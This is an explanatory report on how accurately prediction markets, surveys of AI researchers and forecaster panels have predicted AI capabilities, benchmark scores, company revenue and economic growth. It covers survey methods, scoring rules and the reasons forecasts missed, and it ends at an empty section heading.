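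The comparison with other subjects is rough, because the score depends on how wide a range the question allows. Suppose a forecast spreads its probability evenly over ten units and the answer falls among them. The forecast gave the answer twice the baseline probability if the question allows 20 units, but the same forecast gave it ten times the baseline if the question allows 100. AI questions may also be harder or have attracted less careful work.

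Forecasters underestimated progress on AI tests and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts showed no bias overall. According to Open Philanthropy's analysis, some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, which have little to do with AI. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the results describe a much slower period for AI.

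Accuracy did not decline as the time to settlement grew, but the comparison was mainly between questions of less than a year and those of about two years. Evidence for longer periods comes from other fields. Sempere quotes Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of expert forecasts fell towards chance by about five years ahead. Sempere also cites a later study in which experts' 25-year forecasts of slow-changing features of world politics had a Brier score of 0.07, equivalent to always giving 74% to the right answer. However, forecasters can do well on such questions by expecting little change, which is a poor strategy for AI.

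No study appears to score AI event contracts against an expert panel on the same questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds too few settled AGI forecasts to test anyone's calibration. The LiveBench contract offers one small comparison. In August 2026, Kalshi's price implied a nearly 60% chance of Anthropic winning, while the eight panelists' median forecasts were 35.0% for Anthropic and 36.7% for OpenAI. If Anthropic wins on 31 December, Kalshi will have the better score, but a single result can't show which source is more accurate.

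## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers go to people who publish in the field, whereas traders can bet on AI without knowing much about it. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has run four such surveys with colleagues, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and late 2024. In *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts calls the series the largest and longest-running of its kind.

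Each wave went to researchers who had recently published at leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace and colleagues, 2017) reports the first wave, which covered NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 waves. The 2023 wave added four venues. Researchers from NeurIPS and ICML gave much the same answers as those from the added venues, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain why the forecast dates moved.

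| Wave | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance that machines beat people at every task | Even chance that machines could do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The late-2024 wave had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts published its results in 2026 under the heading "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

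Low response rates would bias the results if people with strong views about AI were the most likely to reply. To prevent this, Grace and colleagues paid respondents and revealed little about the subject in the invitation. This seems to have worked, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. But it also means most respondents were forecasting something they had not thought about much.

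### Turning answers into one date

The main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence. Respondents are told to consider when such machines could exist, even if nobody uses them, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. The survey also asks about specific milestones, 39 of them in 2023, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. A milestone counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year. In 2023 each respondent dated four milestones, so each milestone received about 250 estimates.

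Every answer consists of three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then average the curves:

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

Here $F_i(t)$ is respondent $i$'s probability that the milestone will be reached within $t$ years, and $n$ is the number of respondents. The headline date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

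The headline date is when the respondents' average probability for the milestone reaches 50%, which can differ from the date by which half of them expect it. Suppose five people give the milestone a 95%, 60%, 55%, 10% and 5% chance of happening within 20 years. Three of the five think it more likely than not, but the average is 45%, so the headline date is more than 20 years away.

The curves come from the gamma family, which has only two adjustable numbers, so they usually can't pass through all three points exactly. A gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, so it can't represent the view that the milestone may never be reached. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging depend on judgement.

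### How the dates moved

AI researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. The second shift is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 2023 respondents also gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. All of these forecasts are now out of date, because AI has changed a great deal since they were made.

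For the 32 nearer milestones in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the average predicted date moved only one year earlier, and eleven of the dates moved later. Respondents apparently came to expect the distant goal much sooner, but the steps towards it only slightly sooner.

The waves surveyed mostly new people, but a separate team checked whether individual researchers had changed their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which some of the 2016 respondents took part again. Their forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small to rule out chance. Researchers the team contacted for the first time had similar views to the original 2016 group.

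### One survey, several dates

Grace and colleagues deliberately asked about the same thing in different ways. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The others gave the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The table shows how many years away the 2023 respondents placed human-level performance under each question.

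| Question in 2023 | Years until an even chance |
|---|---|
| Every task: name a year for each probability | 17 |
| Every task: give a probability for each year | 34 |
| Every task: both groups combined | 24 |
| Own research area: extrapolate from progress so far | 19 |
| Every occupation: both groups combined | 93 |

The first two rows are inconsistent. Respondents asked to name a year gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040, which implies a chance above 50% by 2043. Respondents asked for the probability by 2043, or by a year very close to it, gave an average below 50%. Respondents were randomly assigned to the two questions, so the wording must have caused the difference. The same gap, in the same direction, appeared in 2016 and 2022.

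The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still, at 69 years. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for automating every occupation should be no later than the date for automating every task. Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents put it later. They point out that only the question about tasks told people to assume science would continue undisrupted. The question about occupations came after others about surgeons, lorry drivers and similar jobs, and respondents also had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well choose a distant date.

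The wording matters less when comparing waves, because it stayed nearly the same. Even the more cautious half of the 2023 sample expected a shorter wait (34 years) than the whole 2022 sample did (37 years). The change between the two waves is therefore better evidence than either date, although it shows only that researchers came to expect the machines sooner, not when the machines will arrive.

Answers about risk also depend on how the question is worded. Between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from other research, in which a change in wording changed college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk by a factor of almost a million.

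### Checking the milestones

Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) graded the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey and concluded that the experts had got the pace of progress "just right". By Alexander's count, they had dated six milestones too early and six too late. Only one, beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the range they had been 90% sure of, because AI still hadn't managed it.

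The 2022 survey asked about the same milestones, and its answers were much worse. The table gives each survey's median date for some of these milestones. All the outcomes except the last are Alexander's gradings.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
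| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

Three of the milestones had already been reached when the 2022 respondents predicted future dates for them. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, reached five more that respondents had expected to be four to ten years away.

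All nine of the milestones that Alexander counted as reached came earlier than their median dates in the 2022 survey. This comparison overstates the respondents' error, because the earliest median date in that survey was 2024, so anything reached by 2023 had to be early. A fairer test is the probability respondents had given to each milestone being reached so soon, which was below 10% for eight of the nine. If their answers had been well calibrated, no more than about three of the 32 milestones should have been reached that early.

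Alexander suspected that respondents in both years had picked a distance that sounded reasonable. The medians support this. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years away and six were exactly ten. People who say "about seven years" whenever they are asked about school essays would be right in 2016 and wrong in 2022, and neither result would be much evidence of their insight. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone's date moved back by three years. The order in which the 2022 respondents expected milestones to be reached was also almost unrelated to the actual order, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2.

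The verdict of "just right" now looks wrong for the 2016 respondents' longest-range forecast. They expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 2066, the latest date for any of the 32 milestones, and it did so at least forty years sooner.

The late-2024 survey missed by nearly as much. Its median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The survey's example was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. They proved that a fluid pushed by a smooth force can reach infinite speed at a point within a finite time. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours,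 according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). Another OpenAI model then spent 17 hours checking the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, according to 凤凰网's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金* (2026). In November, AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

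The median was therefore 28 years too late, although researchers had answered the question less than two years before. It was also 30 years after the survey, which matches an old joke known as Platt's law. The law, named after the writer Charles Platt, holds that human-level AI is always 30 years away from the date of the forecast.

This is a single milestone, and it attracts attention because the miss was so large. Todd, who had followed AI closely, gave only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. The mistake was also common well beyond the survey. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have named AI solving the Millennium problems as the time to panic. If nearly the whole field thought this was remote, surveying more of its members would not have made the forecast more accurate.

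### What economic surveys have that these lack

In economics, surveys of professionals have held their own against market prices. They have several advantages that surveys of AI researchers don't share.

Surveys of AI researchers lack the quick feedback that macroeconomic surveys provide. The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks much the same group every quarter, mostly about figures that the government publishes within months, so respondents can learn from their errors and outsiders can measure their accuracy. Only 45 of the roughly 740 AI researchers who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016, and nobody can score their predicted dates for high-level machine intelligence until it arrives or those dates pass.

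Track records also show who forecasts well. The prediction polls in the geopolitical tournament became more accurate when they gave more weight to people with good past scores. AI surveys have no such scores, so a thirty-second guess gets the same weight as an answer from a researcher who has studied the question for years.

Economists also start with a good idea of the current inflation rate and, because central banks set targets, of where it will probably settle. The AI researchers surveyed in 2022 misjudged the present, giving future dates for things AI had already done. They also had no equivalent of an inflation target from which to judge where AI progress would settle.

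Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test for slow updating requires known outcomes, and the outcome for the AI surveys' main question isn't known yet. The shift in the forecast from 2060 to 2047 looks like slow updating by the consensus, but different people answered the two surveys.

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the AI survey's question about high-level machine intelligence, compared with about 40 in a typical round of the Philadelphia survey. If individual answers varied equally in both surveys, the AI survey's average would be about six and a half times more precise. But the larger sample only improves the estimate of what AI researchers believe, and most of them made the same error about mathematics.

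Surveys of AI researchers are slow to appear. Blue Chip updates its forecasts every month, so a bad one doesn't last long. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still gave 2047 as the latest large-scale survey result, from answers collected in October 2023. Answers from late 2024 were published in 2026, and that year AI solved the kind of problem that the researchers had forecast for 2054.

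## Forecaster panels on AI capabilities and economic effects

AI researchers who answer surveys almost never find out how accurate they were. Forecaster panels are smaller, and their questions are about events whose outcomes a named source will report, some within a year or two. Enough of these questions have now been resolved to give panels a track record on AI. Most panels underestimated AI progress. Their forecasts of economic growth have been more accurate so far, but the safe guess there was that little would change.

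### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants forecast questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate technology, first alone and then in teams whose members tried to persuade one another. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other participants more accurate.

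A post by Bridget Williams and the institute counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in the tournament, while *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Williams's count is probably right, because the same post says that 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey. The institute found some of the experts through organisations that work on existential risk, so they were not typical of their fields.

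By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

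Individual participants did not beat two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That may have been enough to beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly.

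AI scores rose quickly. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare systems, and on the International Mathematical Olympiad. MATH consists of school competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exams, and QuALITY of questions about long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
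| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less surprised, but it's not clear that they understood AI better. Climate experts also expected faster progress in their field than superforecasters did, which made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. People who specialise in a technology may simply expect faster progress in it, which makes their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast.

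*AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that when an earlier set of forecasts for MATH and MMLU came due in 2022, the actual scores were at the far upper end of what forecasters had thought possible.

The institute also wanted to know whether accuracy on short-range questions could show whose long-range views to trust. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the less accurate ones.

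### The monthly panel

Experts on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answer five or six questions a month. Murphy and colleagues recruited 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters receive $1,000. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

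Only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on the main recruitment lists took part. Of those who did, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. The results hardly changed when Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, but reweighting can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as interest in AI.

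The panel pays prizes for accuracy using a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which people do best by reporting what they believe. For percentiles, a standard rule of this kind works as follows. If a forecaster's 75th percentile is $q$ and the outcome is $x$, the penalty is

$$\begin{cases}0.75\,(x-q) & \text{if } x > q\\ 0.25\,(q-x) & \text{if } x < q\end{cases}$$

If the forecaster believes there is a 25% chance that the outcome will be above $q$, raising $q$ by one point would reduce the penalty by 0.75 points a quarter of the time and increase it by 0.25 points the other three quarters of the time. The expected reduction and increase are both 0.1875 points, so the forecaster gains nothing on average by moving $q$.

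On AI capabilities, events have overtaken several of the panel's forecasts years early.

| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 (experts, mid-2025) | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems (experts, late 2025) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time (experts, spring 2026) | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
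| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath and revenue outcomes come from Todd, as does the 53%.

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that can take experts hours or days. The panel's question covers Tiers 1 to 3 but not Tier 4, whose problems can take weeks. When the panel answered, the best AI score was 19%. Even the public's median forecast for 2030 was 50%, and about 23% of experts expected at least 90% by then.

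Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, has since corrected errors in the benchmark, which raised the scores, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Under the panel's rules, if anyone alters the problems other than by adding Tier 4, the institute will arrange a test on the original set from April 2025. The official result could therefore be lower than 94%, though the corrections don't affect the comparison with the end of 2025, when AI had already reached about 40%.

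The coding result looks more dramatic than it should because the hard set has only 15 problems, as a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* points out. The best models had solved one each when the panel was asked, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five soon afterwards, for a score of 33%. The question counts the best score by any model, so a lucky run can raise the result. A model that could solve a fifth of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 about 16% of the time. But luck is unlikely to explain the later score of 53%, because the same model would solve eight or more problems only about 0.4% of the time.

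The task-length question uses a measure from METR, the length of software task at which an AI system succeeds 80% of the time. Length is the time a human expert needs to do the task. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Before the survey closed on 11 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, and superforecasters' was 3.5.

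The revenue comparison depends on how sales through partners are counted. Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI had counted these sales in full, as Anthropic does. By the end of November OpenAI was at about $50 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). Adding Todd's September figure of about $65 billion for Anthropic gives about $115 billion. The superforecasters' $90 billion was still too low, unless partners kept more than $25 billion of Anthropic's total.

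### What the panel says about the long run

No outside source can settle some of the panel's questions, so these ask panelists to predict the panel's own answers. One asks what share of panelists will choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose "rapid", which Murphy and colleagues first described as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute changed the wording after a reader pointed out the difference, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

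The two readings can differ widely. If everyone is certain that 23 panelists in 100 will choose "rapid", the average answer is 23%, but there is no chance that most panelists will choose it. The average is also 23% if everyone sees a 23% chance that AI will advance so fast that all the panelists choose "rapid".

A similar question asks whether most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The system would have to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 40% (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%. Experts put the 75th percentile for the date, if it happens, at 2065, which gives an overall chance of 60% by then. The overall chance therefore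 reaches 50% in about 2057.

By spring 2026, AI had already passed the experts' 2030 forecast for hard coding problems, but forecasters' long-range views had changed little. That spring the institute repeated a question from the first survey, which asked respondents to compare AI's impact by 2040 with that of earlier technologies on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

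Forecasters also underestimated how soon AI would match them. According to a summary by the institute, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes and disputes this summary. By July 2026, several AI systems had roughly matched the superforecasters' score.

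### A group that expected fast progress

One set of forecasters came much closer. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest opened a survey about 2025, which 421 people answered, mostly its newsletter readers and followers on X. Epoch AI scored the results. About 73% of respondents said they had experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought that if this happened, there was more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

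The table compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Latest figure at the time | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
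| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were nearly exact, two were too low and one, for SWE-bench Verified, was too high. Forecasters had reasoned that companies were competing hard for the top score on that benchmark and that scores usually climb quickly towards the ceiling once they start rising. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development, also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best was 74.5%.

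This group benefited from OpenAI announcing its o3 model while the survey was open, which is why the table gives two figures for SWE-bench and FrontierMath. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that people who answered after the announcement generally expected more progress. Forecasting 40% on FrontierMath is much easier after seeing the score jump from 2% to 24%. The task was also easier because the forecasts covered only one year and every benchmark had past scores to extrapolate.

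Their general outlook probably helped too. AI improved quickly in 2025, so a group that expected quick improvement would tend to look accurate. Within the group, however, people who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who gave later dates, though the difference could be chance.

The panel's forecasts are a rough check on how much timing matters. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast 32% on FrontierMath and says that most other panelists forecast less. Todd says the forecast was for the end of 2026, but the panel was asked about the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030, so it may have been for 2025. Either way, most panelists must have expected less than 32% by the end of 2025, since a record score can't fall. They had more information than AI Digest's respondents, who had forecast 40% months earlier, so better information can't be the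 whole reason for the first group's success. The panelists may have relied too much on the 19% in the question's background notes, which came from Epoch AI's testing and was lower than the 24% OpenAI had announced for o3.

AI Digest's respondents did worse on questions without a good record to extrapolate. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its models' risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, though three related questions are a small test.

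The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, partly because it started from an outdated figure. The survey listed the companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but by the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion, a 4.8-fold increase.

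### Todd's scoring and the logarithmic scale

In October 2026 Todd compared eighteen months of forecasts by several groups and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but also expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were the main exception, and Todd thinks they were only a little too optimistic. Their six-month predictions typically came true in six to eighteen months. Leaders rarely make predictions precise enough to score, though, so their place in the ranking is a matter of judgement. Experts also don't always expect faster progress than superforecasters. In spring 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert.

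Of Todd's own five formal forecasts, three were within the range Todd had given and two were much too low. One of the three, $225 billion in yearly revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, now looks too high, because OpenAI is at about $50 billion and the others would need $175 billion between them.

Todd gives two reasons for being too slow. The first is thinking in percentage points rather than multiples. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Someone who thinks in points sees the rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of 2 points and expects 12% to follow 10%.

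FrontierMath scores are an example of how much the choice of scale matters. The best score was 19% in mid-April 2025 and 40.7% at the end of December. The table extrapolates that change over the next eight and a half months, to mid-September 2026. The third rule uses odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved, which can grow without limit while the score stays below 100%.

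| Rule | Change from April to December 2025 | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same gain in points | +21.7 points | 62% |
| Same multiple of the score | × 2.14 | 87% |
| Same multiple of the odds | × 2.93 | 67% |

The actual score was 94%, so the logarithmic rule came closest, although Epoch AI's corrections may account for some of the difference. The rule can't work for long on a percentage, since one more step would put the score at 187%. It also overshoots as scores approach 100%. When o3 came out, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55% to 71.7%. Another rise by the same multiple would have taken it to 93%, but a year later the best score was 80.9%.

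Task length has no ceiling, so the logarithmic rule suits it better. One panelist read METR's results as showing that task length grows by a factor of four to ten each year, and Murphy and colleagues think the true rate is probably in that range. Starting from 1.5 hours in April 2026, those rates would give 4 to 7.5 hours by the end of December. The experts' median forecast for that date, 3.4 hours, implies growth by a factor of only about 3.2 a year. If task length grew fourfold each year, the 3.1 hours that METR measured in May would become 8 hours around the beginning of 2027, but the median expert expected 8 hours in 2030.

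The second reason is that Todd was unsure which trend to extend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new, but the new pace continued. Such a compromise is reasonable when both trends are plausible, even though it will be wrong whichever one holds. Interest rate forecasters faced the same difficulty when judging how much of each fall was permanent.

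Even people who watch AI closely have underestimated its progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a mid-January forecast of AI task length that looked clearly too cautious by early March.

### One surprise or many

These misses are not fully independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are correlated with scores on the other three benchmarks in the survey, perhaps because all five reflect the same general ability. If so, a forecaster who misjudges how fast that ability improves will be wrong about all five.

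The 2022 tournament shows what a difference this makes. The superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the outcomes had been unrelated, the chance of all four would have been

$$0.093 \times 0.072 \times 0.201 \times 0.023 \approx 0.00003$$

or about 1 in 32,000, which would mean that the superforecasters were hopeless at judging AI. But if the same burst of progress would produce all four, the chance of all four could be as high as that of the least likely one, 2.3%. For the experts, the same two calculations give 1 in 500 and 8.6%. Neither group did well, but an 8.6% event is an ordinary surprise.

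A formula from statistics gives a sense of how little several related questions add. If $n$ forecast errors have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average is only as informative as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

unrelated errors. With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.7, that is 5 / 3.8, or about 1.3. A panel that underestimates five benchmarks in a year has therefore made little more than one mistake. The revenue forecasts are related to the benchmarks too, because better models sell more.

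The reply has limits, because the surprises came in different years. Forecasters were too low on the benchmarks that came due in 2022, on those in the tournament, and on those in 2025 and 2026. If each of these three rounds had been equally likely to come out too high or too low, all three would have been too low one time in eight. That is suggestive but not strong evidence that forecasters tend to guess low, and AI Digest's respondents, who forecast the same benchmarks in the same year, did not share the error on FrontierMath. Because errors are correlated across benchmarks, forecasters who have learned to raise their estimates will be too high on every benchmark at once if progress slows.

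Disagreement among experts is little protection against a shared mistake. Murphy and colleagues split the spread of the panel's forecasts into two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sigma_i^2}_{\text{each person's uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement between people}}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the mean of person $i$'s forecast, $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation and $\bar\mu$ is the average of everyone's means. Across the panel's questions the two parts were almost equal, at 49% and 51%. Suppose half of a panel expects a score of 50% and the other half 70%, and each person has a standard deviation of 10 points. Each part is then 100, and the standard deviation of the combined forecast is about 14 points. A result of 94% would still be more than two standard deviations above the panel's average of 60%, and well above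 the 70% that the higher half expected.

### Forecasts of economic growth

Better AI may not make the economy much larger, and the panels are far more cautious in forecasting growth than in forecasting AI. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% over the medium term and 1.7% over the long run.

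Respondents also forecast growth for three possible states of AI in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does years of research in months or days. Experts expected growth of around 4% a year in that case, and economists, taken separately, expected 3.5%. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall, or around 10 million lost jobs. These would be large changes, but the United States economy grew at about that rate after the Second World War.

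Growth of 4% is far below the 30% that Chow and colleagues assumed when they looked for signs of transformative AI in bond yields. After 20 years, an economy growing at 2.5% a year is 1.6 times its original size, one growing at 4% is 2.2 times and one growing at 30% is 190 times. Economists attributed their caution to slow adoption, an ageing population, possible shortages of infrastructure and the decades that earlier technologies took to spread. Optimists dispute whether that history applies to machines that can do most human work.

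Karger and colleagues separated disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and found that the second matters more for long-run forecasts. To see how it can, suppose two economists both expect 3.5% growth under rapid AI progress and 2% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the other 10%. Their overall forecasts are 2.6% and 2.15%, less than half a point apart. If instead both give rapid progress a 25% chance and still expect 2% growth otherwise, but one expects rapid progress to bring 8% growth and the other 2.5%, their forecasts are 3.5% and about 2.1%, a gap of about 1.4 points.

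This means news of faster AI progress shouldn't change most experts' growth forecasts much, because those forecasts could be right even if the experts' benchmark forecasts were all wrong.

Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and there has been none. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised US output by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports. He put the gain at about 0.6% when he included the effect of the stock market boom. He called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

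This success is weak evidence that forecasters understand AI's economic effects. A forecast of little change is usually right for a large economy over a year or two, and the no-change rule also did well in the 2022 tournament. AI companies are also still small relative to the economy. Revenue of $100 billion is about a third of one percent of US output, which is roughly $30 trillion. Forecasters could be wrong about that revenue by a factor of two, as AI Digest's respondents were, and the error would barely affect their growth forecasts.

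Workers' use of AI is a more sensitive measure, and the panel's forecast for it was too low, perhaps because the panelists were given too low a starting figure. Todd says that most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues had shown them a starting figure of 2%, from an early version of a study. A later version put the figure for November 2024 at between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If use started at 2%, it nearly tripled, while the panelists had expected it to double. If it started at 4.1%, it rose by about 40%, which is slower growth than they had expected.

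## How much weight each source deserves on AI questions

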